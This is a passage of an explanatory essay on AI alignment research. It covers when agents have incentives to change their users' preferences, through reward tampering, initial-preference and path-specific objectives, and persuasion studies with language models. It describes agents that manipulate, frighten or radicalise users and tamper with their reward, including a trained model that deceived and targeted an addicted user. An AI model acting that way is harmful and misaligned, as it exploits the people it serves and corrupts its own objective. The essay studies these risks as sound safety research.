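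They also prove that, whatever the numbers are, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on $X$ only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to $X$ and on to the score. When such a path exists, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. A diagram can therefore rule out the incentive, but it can't show that a design has it or how strong it is.

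The test also explains why the agent can't gain by tampering with the initial preferences themselves. The recommender might well score higher if the user had started with different opinions, but no arrow runs from its decision back to those opinions. This holds only if someone records the preferences before the agent acts. If the assistant conducts the interview that establishes what Alice wants, an arrow runs from its questions to the record, and it could raise its score by asking leading questions.

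*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Both require the same kind of path, so a design without one also rules out deliberate manipulation. Neither idea covers side effects. If a person's opinions don't affect the score, there is no instrumental control incentive over them, even if a best policy changes them every time. Carroll and colleagues' broader influence incentive includes such cases, so they say the initial-preference objective removes only "direct" incentives.

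### From self-rewriting programs to reward tampering

The idea of judging the future by a fixed reward function began with a worry about machines changing themselves. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. The program makes a change only after proving that it leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and its initial axioms define utility. As Schmidhuber explains on the website Serious Science, the change must be useful "in the sense of the present utility function". The program therefore can't justify switching to an easier goal on the grounds that it would score higher on that goal.

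A fixed utility rule doesn't by itself protect a person from being changed. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of reward signals that the machine receives from outside, and one sample axiom adds 3 to the total whenever a certain input reads "11". If a person sends that input, the machine can still gain by changing the person. A recommender that counts clicks also has a fixed rule. To remove the incentive, a designer has to apply the fixed rule to what happens in the world instead of to the person's later signals.

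Researchers including Orseau and Ring (2011) and Hibbard (2012) developed this approach. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) summarises how it works. The agent simulates the states that each policy would probably lead to, then scores them with its "current or initial reward function".

The fullest analysis is a paper that first circulated in 2019, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) revised as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. The paper credits Schmidhuber as perhaps the first to run into the problem, and calls the solution current-reward-function optimisation. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums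 and the redesigned agent, deciding at time $k$, maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The same change of subscript turns the real-time objective into the initial-preference objective, provided that $k$ stays at the start. In the paper, $k$ moves forward as the agent acts, so new targets replace old ones. But Carroll and colleagues note that one of the paper's algorithms essentially encodes the initial-preference objective.

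The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can step on two tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1, and visiting the user sets both values correctly. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent permanently tied to the initial reward function would gain nothing from the tiles, since its score would never use the new values, and it would have no reason to avoid the user. But it would keep collecting rocks forever, because removing the reason to tamper doesn't correct the mistake in the initial reward function.

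### The conditions

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which plans as if its target will never change has no reason to influence the reward function, provided two conditions hold. The reward function must be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Rewards must also be "state-based", meaning that they depend only on the state of the world and not on the reward function at the time.

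When applied to a person, the conditions block two routes by which later preferences could affect the score. The state-based condition blocks the direct route. The initial-preference objective mostly meets this condition because it scores every step with $R_{\theta_0}$, whose only inputs are states and actions. The private condition blocks the route through the world, and corresponds to the derivation's assumption that $\theta_t$ is not an input to $P$.

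A third way the agent could benefit is through its own later decisions, because it might watch the person and adjust. The derivation showed that this is useless when the agent knows $\theta_0$ and the person's preferences reveal nothing about what the world will do next. But real agents have to estimate what the person wanted at the start, and the person's later reactions may hold clues. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent learning a fixed reward function from a user's feedback may have a reason to make that feedback more informative. This is often welcome, but they warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

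They acknowledge that these conditions can easily fail and that many real settings may not fully satisfy them. For example, an agent that other agents can inspect might alter its own reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, in which case the reward function isn't private. Still, the reward function is plausibly private in their main case, where it runs as a program on a nearby computer, because usually only the agent it scores responds to that program.

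### When the reward function belongs to a person

People, unlike such programs, act on what they want. If Alice stops caring about her health, she'll buy different food, skip her walks and perhaps stop opening the assistant. Her preferences affect the world through her actions, so the private condition usually fails.

Two diagrams from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper show the difference. In the one for reward modelling, a person's preferences shape the feedback they give, and the feedback affects the agent's reward but not the next state of the world. The other shows cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an agent act in the same environment and only the human knows the reward function. Here the human's preferences guide the human's actions, which help determine the next state. Both diagrams treat those preferences as fixed. If we let the agent affect them, the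 second diagram contains this path:

$$\text{agent's action} \to \text{later preferences} \to \text{person's action} \to \text{next state} \to \text{reward}$$

The reward at the end can still be the one that $\theta_0$ assigns, but in the derivation $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ becomes $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$. The preference state $\theta_t$ now affects how the world changes as well as how the person changes, so it no longer drops out of the sum.

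Suppose Alice's initial reward function gives 1 point for each healthy dinner and 0 for any other, and she makes her own dinner. While she cares about her health, nine in ten of her dinners are healthy. If she stops caring, four in ten are. Over ten dinners, an assistant that keeps her caring can expect 9 points, and one that lets her stop can expect 4. The assistant gets no points for her later approval, so her later preferences make a 5-point difference only because they affect what she eats.

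If the assistant controlled all her food, the difference would be zero. The private condition is therefore easiest to meet for people who have no say in the outcome, but that is not a good reason to prefer such arrangements. An assistant that leaves its user free to act will nearly always be able to use what the user wants in some way.

Even the redesigned recommender may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Its diagram has no arrow from those opinions to whether the user comes back tomorrow. If partisans open the app more often than moderates, and each visit gives the system another post to score, a system trained over many visits has an incentive to make users partisan, even though the model of the user's original preferences would still score every post correctly.

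A developer can remove the arrow during training, for example by using a simulated user whose behaviour doesn't depend on changing preferences. The agent then can't learn in training that it gains from changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues observe that earlier work generally judged incentives by the causal structure of the training setup, while their own definition is based on what actually happens to people. The arrow still exists outside the simulation, so an agent that keeps learning after release could discover it.

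### Indifference and protection

When both conditions hold, the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a change in the person. If a stranger began persuading natural Bob that the moon landings were faked, and interrupting would lower the agent's score by one point, the best policy would be to let the stranger continue, provided that Bob's new beliefs didn't otherwise affect the score.

Someone who wants the agent to protect their current preferences needs an initial reward function that values those preferences. Parfit's young Russian wanted to remain a socialist as well as to give away his land. If his reward function included that wish, the score would depend on his later preferences, and the state-based condition would fail. The agent would then have a reason to keep him a socialist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only implicitly, because its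 reward functions score states and actions, not changes from one preference state to another.

Without such a goal, even a slight advantage elsewhere can decide what happens to the person. In the invented example, the redesigned recommender estimates 50% for the political post and 40% for the neutral one, so it shows the political post. The user still becomes a partisan, as under the original design, though the system now gains nothing from the change.

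## What happens to preferences the agent has no reason to protect?

The redesigned recommender made its user a partisan only as a side effect. If the neutral post had been more appealing, the user would have stayed a moderate. Whether an agent changes a person's preferences as a side effect therefore depends on which actions happen to score best for other reasons.

Carroll and colleagues imagine the simplest case, an agent whose score depends only on how randomly it behaves. Suppose it runs Bob's feed and tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to expose him to conspiracy theories. Over three steps, Bob keeps his natural preferences throughout only if the agent doesn't expose him at either of the first two, which has a one in four chance. Over ten steps, the chance is one in 512.

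Random exposure doesn't push Bob in a consistent direction, since half the tosses return him to his natural state. But an agent scored by a person's initial preferences repeats whatever suited that person at the start, so its side effects can push them the same way for as long as it runs.

### Clickbait and the disillusioned user

Carroll and colleagues give an example of a recommender that can show either ordinary news or clickbait. A normal user gives clickbait the higher reward at first, but seeing it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers the rewards they give from then on. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

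| Who judges | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal user | +2 | +3 |
| Disillusioned user | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the user starts out normal, the horizon is ten steps, and disillusionment is permanent. Under the initial-preference objective, constant clickbait scores 30 and constant news scores 20, so the agent should show clickbait every time. The user becomes disillusioned after the first step, but the normal user's reward function still applies to the other nine. Under the real-time objective, constant clickbait scores 3, because the disillusioned user's reward function applies to every step after the first. The best real-time policy is to show news nine times and then clickbait once, which scores 21. Likewise, in the paper, when the user starts out normal, the initial-preference agent always shows clickbait, while the real-time agent saves it for the last step.

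The initial-preference objective protected natural Bob only because he hated the material that would change him. The normal user likes that material, so the objective doesn't protect them.

A longer horizon can help a real-time agent here, because users who lose trust eventually click less. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. But a longer horizon makes the problem worse for the initial-preference agent. With the numbers above, clickbait leads by 10 points over ten steps and by 100 over a hundred.

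The mistake in this example could lie in the record of the user's preferences. People click on headlines they don't value, and if a developer asked about their considered wishes, they might rate clickbait below news, which would solve the problem here. But asking works in general only if people can foresee how each item will affect them. To protect their trust, the normal user would have to lower their rating of each piece of clickbait according to how much it would reduce their trust, and few people could say how much that is.

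### Objectives that leave out the person

Some researchers want agents to be indifferent to people's preferences by design. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, perhaps because there is no right way to rank its possible values or because nobody trusts the designers to write the ranking down. It is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily lead to harm. A person's political beliefs may be both. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove an agent's incentive to control such beliefs than try to specify which beliefs people should have.

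Their method compares each possible action $a$ with a default action $\bar{a}$. The designer first works out how the delicate state, $\mathbf{Z}$, would develop after the default action. The agent then predicts what each action would do to the rest of the world, while assuming that the delicate state follows its default course whatever the agent does. In simplified notation, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these quantities and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

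$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, \mathbf{Z}_a)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

The second is a path-specific objective because it counts only effects that reach the score through paths that avoid the delicate state. The designer can find the default course by simulating a policy they trust, writing a rule for how the delicate state usually drifts, or holding that state fixed at a recorded value. Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model of a user's original preferences, described in the previous section, as an example of the last option.

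Holding preferences fixed in this way removes more incentives than the initial-preference objective does. Under the initial-preference objective, Alice's assistant had a reason to keep her caring about her health, because she made her own dinners. Under a path-specific objective that fixes her preferences at the start, the assistant would predict the same score whether or not she stopped caring, so it would gain nothing by keeping her as she was. But its prediction is wrong whenever her preferences change.

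The method also needs a simulation. Experiments on real people can't measure these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, because an experimenter can't show someone a post and also leave them with the opinions they would have had without it.

In a toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short one. When Farquhar and colleagues gave this agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the clear path.

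Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because the agent can adapt to changes it didn't aim to cause. The flexibility is less reassuring when the delicate state is someone's opinions. A recommender that planned from its user's current opinions in the same way wouldn't radicalise the user to get more clicks, but if it radicalised the user by accident, it would make use of the result.

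### A recommender that changes its users anyway

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as robust against unmotivated action. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions.

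They then tested the method in a simulation where preferences were not stable. It had ten types of user, ten types of article and twenty environments, in which small neural networks learned to predict what users would click on. Three things happened as the system ran:

- A user who clicked became more loyal and so appeared more often.
- Users became slightly more interested in whatever type of article they saw, whether or not they clicked.
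- Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst.

The copying creates the incentive to change users, because a recommender that has made its users more predictable performs better and is more likely to be copied, even if it never plans ahead. Farquhar and colleagues removed this incentive by changing the score that determined which recommenders to copy. One version scored them as though users still had their original preferences, which makes it close to a test of the initial-preference objective. Another used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user would like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

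All three versions slowed the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced the accuracy of the recommendations, and loyalty grew about as fast as before, as the designers intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

The users' preferences still drifted in this simulation. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, because a recommender that correctly identifies a user's favourite topic keeps showing it, and each showing strengthens the preference. The user's tastes therefore narrow even though the recommender has no incentive to narrow them.

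An earlier technique called context-swapping shows the same effect. It moves recommenders between groups of users, so each one benefits less from the changes it caused. In the simulation, swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. But it later made the recommendations more accurate, and by the end of training it had increased the drift.

### Is unintended change milder?

Farquhar and colleagues hope that an agent with no reason to change people will do them less harm than one that has a reason. The puzzle box shows why this might be true. An agent that gains from opening the box has a reason to keep trying until it finds the right spots, whereas an indifferent agent would find them only by luck.

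*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes what the search for weak spots can look like in a language model. The researchers took a safety-trained model and used reinforcement learning to train it to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, but in rare cases it began to manipulate and deceive users. One such user, Pedro, had a methamphetamine addiction that was recorded in the model's memory. An agent scored by Pedro's starting preferences would gain nothing from his approval as such, so it would have less reason than this model to single him out.

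Carroll and colleagues still count both kinds of change as influence, because the case for treating side effects as milder depends on stability, and many real settings don't appear to be stable. As evidence, they cite Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a rule in the simulation made the users more interested in what they saw. The simulation shows that harmful drift can remain after an incentive is removed, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is hard to establish, since one counterexample can show that a system is unstable but no number of harmless examples can prove that it is stable. They expect the degree of stability to vary from one setting to another.

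They also describe a worrying case for anyone relying on indifference, in which the content a user finds most interesting, given how they see the world now, is also the content that would radicalise them. Serving the user's present preferences then leads the agent directly to that content, so it doesn't have to find it by chance. The clickbait example works the same way. Indifference is probably a real safeguard when the best actions have nothing to do with the harmful ones, but almost no safeguard when they are the same actions.

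Carroll and colleagues' broader count seems right for deciding whether to release an agent, because users will live with both instrumental changes and side effects. The distinction still matters for fixing the agent, because removing an incentive can stop instrumental change but not a side effect that never depended on one.

### Making the agent pay for the change

Another approach is to predict how an agent would change people and include that change in the agent's score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a neural network on records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose, so that it could infer each user's preferences and predict the next ones. The developer can then run the network forward to estimate how a new recommender would change people before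 anyone uses it.

The developer also needs to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good or bad changes. They define a few "safe shifts" and flag large departures from them. One safe shift, which they call very crude, is no change from the starting preferences. The other is whatever change would have happened under random recommendations, their stand-in for having no recommender. The new objective adds three scores together with equal weight:

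$$\hat{r}(u_t) + \hat{r}(u_0) + \hat{r}(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Each term is the value of the item the user picked, judged by a different set of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had under random recommendations. The second term is the initial-preference objective, so it makes up a third of the score.

In the simulation, each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all users started with tastes clustered around 130°. Users whose tastes moved towards 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more by pushing them there. Users also tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The table gives average totals over 1,000 users. A myopic recommender considers only the next choice, and a long-term one uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total.

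| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that were worthless on average by their starting preferences. With the penalty, the average value of users' choices by those preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of about 30% slight, but it would matter to a company that earns its money from engagement. The penalised recommender still got only 8% less engagement than the myopic one without a penalty.

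In that test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. A real developer couldn't do this, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the neural network's predictions. The penalty then reduced engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the score by starting preferences from −1.24 to 5.61. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the penalised recommender first, so a developer could have used them to choose between the two but not to judge how much harm the worse one would do.

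The starting-preference term worked here partly because these users chose their own items. Someone whose tastes have changed picks different items from the list, and those picks have a low value under the starting preferences. The recommender therefore had an instrumental reason to keep people's preferences close to where they began, as Alice's assistant did. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that holds preferences still, so they added the comparison with random recommendations.

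The penalty compares how different preferences would value the chosen items, so it also misses changes in a user's tastes that don't affect the value of those items. The researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous, and gave the method the rule by which users turn preferences into choices. They say that real users are likely to be more complicated, partly because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

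Real users may also disengage. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a platform that earns a point for every click, and compares users who click at a constant rate with users who later lower their rate. Earlier models often assumed passive users who always click. A platform that counts real clicks would lose points as users withdrew, which would give it some reason to change its behavior. A recommender scored by a frozen model of the same users would keep earning points for clicks the real users had stopped making.

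## Why might the agent still change a person's preferences on purpose?

The clickbait recommender disillusioned its users by accident. An agent scored by a person's initial preferences can also have a reason to change that person deliberately, because what people want affects what they do. Alice's assistant had a reason to keep her caring about her health, because nine in ten of her dinners were healthy when she cared about it. If all ten would be healthy when she was terrified of illness, the assistant would score highest by terrifying her, according to the standard she set when she first asked for help.

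To put this generally, let $G_0$ again be the total reward that the starting person gives to a whole history, and let $V(\theta)$ be its average value if the person acts on preferences $\theta$ from now on:

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \text{the person acts on } \theta\right]$$

If changing the person costs the agent $c$ points along the way, the agent gains from the change whenever there is some other preference state $\theta'$ for which

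$$V(\theta') - c > V(\theta_0)$$

Both sides use the same reward function, $R_{\theta_0}$, so the difference comes entirely from how the person behaves. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the outcomes that are best by a person's initial preferences may tend to occur when those preferences have changed, or may even be impossible to reach without that change.

The agent might change a person's preferences mainly because weakness of will or ignorance keeps people from getting what they want, and different preferences could lead them to act in ways that better satisfy their original ones. If a person always did what best served their own wants, the agent would usually gain nothing by changing those wants. An exception is negotiation, where a reputation for stubbornness can help because other people respond to it.

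### Charlie and the water

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man called Charlie (not the user of the therapy chatbot), who drinks 1 unit of water a day but wants to drink 2. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can do nothing, or it can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for 3 or 4 units. His reward function penalizes missing his target and worrying about his water intake.

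| What the AI does | Charlie wants | Charlie drinks | Score by his starting preferences | Score by his current preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Persuades him to want 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

After the persuasion, Charlie drinks exactly what he originally wanted, so the result scores 0 by his initial preferences. By his new preferences it scores −5, because he is still one unit short of his target and is also anxious. The initial-preference agent doesn't push him to aim for 4, because he would then drink 3, more than he originally wanted.

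The persuasion takes effect from the second step, so over ten steps it scores a total of −1 by Charlie's starting preferences, while doing nothing scores −10. By the preferences he has at each step, the persuasion scores −46 and doing nothing still scores −10, so a real-time agent would not persuade him. In Bob's example, by contrast, the real-time agent did have a reason to change the person.

This is a clear case of instrumental change, because frightening Charlie improves the agent's score only if it changes his target. If his target stayed at 2, he would go on drinking 1 unit and the score wouldn't improve.

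Charlie's starting reward function leaves out the harm. It includes the worry he feels when he aims for 2 units, but it has no term for the anxiety he would feel if he aimed for 3.

### Derek the poet

The later self can lose much more than this. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

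In the paper, the later Derek gives −10 to every step he spends as a poet. Suppose that the ambitious Derek gives +10 to each of those steps and 0 to a step without poetry (both numbers are invented). Write $L$ for the later Derek's loss per step, so that $L = 10$ in the paper. If Derek starts writing at the second step and never stops, the totals over $H$ steps are

$$\text{by his starting preferences: } 10(H-1) \qquad\qquad \text{by his preferences at each step: } -L(H-1)$$

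Over ten steps, these come to 90 and −90. If $L$ were 1,000, they would come to 90 and −9,000, but the agent would act the same way because $L$ doesn't appear in the total it maximises. We can make the later Derek as miserable as we like without changing the agent's best policy, which is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they call the result "arbitrarily bad" by the real-time standard. A longer horizon makes it worse, since each extra step adds 10 to the agent's score and subtracts $L$ from Derek's.

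The loss has no limit partly because the agent's encouragement always works in this model. A real poet who hated writing could quit, so the agent would have to keep persuading him to continue. The damage would then depend on how much misery the agent could persuade him to put up with.

The penalised objective from the previous section would also lead the agent to push Derek into poetry. A step as a poet scores −10 by his current preferences, 10 by his starting preferences and 10 by the preferences he would have had without the agent, since he would have stayed ambitious. The total is 10, compared with 0 for a step without poetry. But this objective does limit the damage, because once Derek's unhappiness exceeds 20 points a step, the total turns negative and the agent scores higher by leaving him alone.

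Strictly speaking, Derek's change in preferences is a side effect. The agent deliberately gets him to write, but it would score just as well if he loved writing instead of hating it. Only Charlie's example shows that an agent can benefit from the new preferences themselves.

### How contrived are these examples?

A reader could object that both stories were designed to make the objective look bad. Carroll and colleagues concede that the dehydration example is a little implausible, but they argue that simple examples are enough to prove that such failures exist. They also tried to choose numbers that a person might plausibly report if a developer asked them in each state. They leave tests in realistic settings with real human data to future work.

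This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a fixed target removes every reason to influence people, but it doesn't show how often the problem would arise. The problem requires someone to fall short of a goal and some other belief or desire to bring them closer to it, and these conditions seem common. For example, people who are always ten minutes late sometimes set their own watches ten minutes fast, which is a harmless version of what the AI does to Charlie.

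The AI's short list of actions is more artificial. Suppose it could also remind Charlie to drink, and the reminder always got him to 2 units without changing his target. Reminding him would then earn the same score as frightening him. The influence incentive would disappear, because at least one best policy would leave his preferences unchanged.

But if the reminder worked on only nine days in ten, it would score −0.1 a day on average by his starting preferences, and frightening him would score 0. The agent would choose to frighten him to gain a tenth of a point a day, leaving the later Charlie about five points a day worse off. So the problem depends on how well the gentler methods work compared with the harsher ones. A more capable agent would probably be better at both, and it's hard to say which would improve faster.

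### Is the agent just helping?

Charlie wanted to drink 2 units of water, and now he does, which someone might call good service. Carroll and colleagues don't rule this out. They mark the agent's behaviour as hard to assess in Charlie's case but undesirable in Derek's. They also point out that influence may be the main reason to use a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

The case for calling it help is stronger than you would expect from the −5. All of Charlie's possible reward functions, including the anxious ones, rank persuading him to want 3 above doing nothing. A man who aims for 3 units would still rather drink 2 than 1. His anxiety doesn't affect this ranking because it applies equally to both outcomes.

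The harm only shows up when we compare the −1 that Charlie gave before with the −5 he gives afterwards. That comparison assumes a point means the same to Charlie at both times, an assumption Carroll and colleagues questioned in Bob's case. They say that, whatever the limits of real-time reward as a measure, it still seems undesirable to leave someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they no longer hold. This is a fair point about Derek, but it applies less well to Charlie, who still wants to drink more water.

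Unlike Charlie's, Derek's earlier and later selves disagree about what the assistant should do. The later Derek would prefer that it had done nothing, so anyone who says its encouragement helped him has to explain why the earlier Derek's ambition matters more. Parfit's view of successive selves might give a reason to favor the earlier Derek, but it could equally support the later one.

Whether an agent is helping also depends on its method. A doctor might frighten a patient with accurate facts about dehydration, and the patient might be grateful. An assistant that exaggerated the danger would get the same result by deceiving him. The initial-preference objective does not distinguish between these methods unless Charlie's initial preferences cover how the agent may persuade him.

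### Could the starting preferences forbid manipulation?

A natural remedy is to record the ban as one of the person's initial preferences. Natural Bob did something like this when he gave −100 to every exposure to conspiracy theories, even after he had come to like the theories. Charlie could give −100 to being frightened about water, and the agent would then leave him alone or use reminders.

A ban on changing a person's preferences deters the agent only if the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by breaking it. Over $H$ steps, frightening Charlie gains the agent $H - 1$ points by his starting preferences. If he set a single 5-point penalty for changing his target, it would deter the agent only over fewer than six steps. An assistant that counted each day as a step and worked with him for a year would gain 364 points and lose 5. The penalty would have to apply at every step, as Bob's did,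 or grow with the number of steps.

A bigger difficulty is describing what the ban covers. In the model, "frighten Charlie" is a single action with a label. A real assistant's actions are sentences, and a sentence about the symptoms of dehydration may inform one person and terrify another. To tell these cases apart, the reward function has to take into account what the sentence does to the listener:

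$$R_{\theta_0}(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

The DR-MDP's reward functions don't take the two extra inputs, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding inputs like these might better capture which influence is legitimate.

A developer who followed this suggestion would need to learn how the person feels about changes they have never experienced and methods they have never encountered. The agent would need to estimate the person's preferences during a conversation accurately enough to notice when they were about to change. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as manipulation. A ban on every change would prevent the assistant from teaching Charlie anything that affected what he wants. A ban on only illegitimate changes would require an account of legitimacy, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about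 this. Scoring later preferences can also give the agent a reason to keep people's preferences from changing at all.

Even a perfectly worded ban on changing a person's preferences works only for people who want one. Derek's ambition never depended on being happy, so an assistant that accurately followed his initial preferences might push him as hard as it could. On the day she leaves the doctor's office, Alice might want to be pushed just as hard on her diet.

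### Learning to influence a partner

All of this assumes that an agent could find and use such methods. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong et al., 2023) suggests that an agent doesn't necessarily need examples of them to learn from. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it experiment on people. The recordings in this study came from pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup together.

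People often play this game badly, and recordings of one player successfully steering another are hard to find. Hong and colleagues proposed that an agent could still learn to steer a partner by combining pieces of behaviour from different recordings, which they call "stitching". One recording might show a player putting a plate on a counter, and another might show a player picking up a nearby plate and using it to serve the soup. An agent that combined the two could learn to leave a plate where its partner will see it, so that the partner serves the soup.

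The agent doesn't need to know anything about persuasion to influence its partner. It only needs to learn which of its actions tend to come before a high score, and its partner's reactions are part of that pattern. Hong and colleagues were also interested in longer-lasting influence on the strategy behind a partner's moves.

The scoring in such a game, like a person's starting preferences, stays the same whatever the partner comes to want. But everyone agrees on what counts as playing well, and Carroll and colleagues describe this research as training AI to influence people beneficially in settings with an undisputed goal. A partner who changes strategy to serve more soup may not have changed their preferences, so the game is only a rough parallel to Charlie or Derek.

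### How far language models can shift attitudes

Experiments with language models come closer to changing what people think. In all the trials below, researchers decided in advance which way to move people's views, so the trials measure the models' ability to persuade. None trained a model on users' starting preferences and found that it began persuading people on its own.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) shows how such a trial works. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model. In the treatment group, the researchers told the model to argue for a set position using a strategy picked at random from eight. They measured persuasion by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the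 conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

An agent that benefits from changing a person needs the change to last, or must keep renewing it. The longest follow-up here, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), covered 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. By then, 14% of the AI's original effect on their attitudes remained, compared with 5% of the expert human persuaders' effect, which was too little to detect.

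The same researchers compared the model Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers asking for donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either on a new decision about donating. This matters for Charlie's example because the AI's gain there depended on what he drank, so it would have gained nothing by changing his opinion if he went on behaving as before.

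Covert influence might work differently, because people don't know to resist it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a pilot with 4,423 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. For some of them, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. For the rest, the instructions were to give a balanced account.

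| When the researchers measured attitudes | Difference between the groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Week 3, with the instructions active | 0.17 |
| Week 6 | 0.10 |
| Weeks 8 to 11 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Final survey, nine weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

A shift of 0.17 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile, so even the largest effect was small. The change in one belief lasted longer than the rest, with agreement that scientists consider social media harmful still about 0.1 standard deviations lower in week 11. The researchers hadn't registered the pilot in advance. They also compared the persuasive instructions with balanced ones, so the results don't show how much either differed from an ordinary chatbot.

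Two other experiments tried to change something deeper than an opinion, but followed people for only two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested with 400 participants whether talking with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate and almost identical after 14 days. However, the estimate of the change over those two weeks was imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval included a loss of nearly half the original effect.

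In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models, each programmed with a different moral outlook. The researchers tested participants' moral inclinations a week before the discussions and again two weeks after, which they considered long enough to tell a real change of values from brief compliance. The social media pilot gives a reason to doubt this, because more than half of its effect remained in week 6 but was no longer detectable by the final survey. If the pilot had stopped at two weeks, its researchers could easily have mistaken the effect for a lasting change.

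Fading matters less for an assistant that someone talks to every day, since it can repeat the persuasion. Charlie's AI could mention dehydration each morning, and Derek's would encourage him for as long as he kept writing. But repetition doesn't guarantee success. In the main experiment that followed the social media pilot, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views.

The results of these trials are also averages, and each model had to push a position the researchers had chosen. An agent trained for a high score could concentrate on the people and subjects where persuasion works best, as the approval-seeking model did with Pedro. An agent scored by people's starting preferences would instead look for people whose behaviour, after their preferences changed, would best satisfy the preferences they started with.

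## When does such an agent keep a person from changing their mind?

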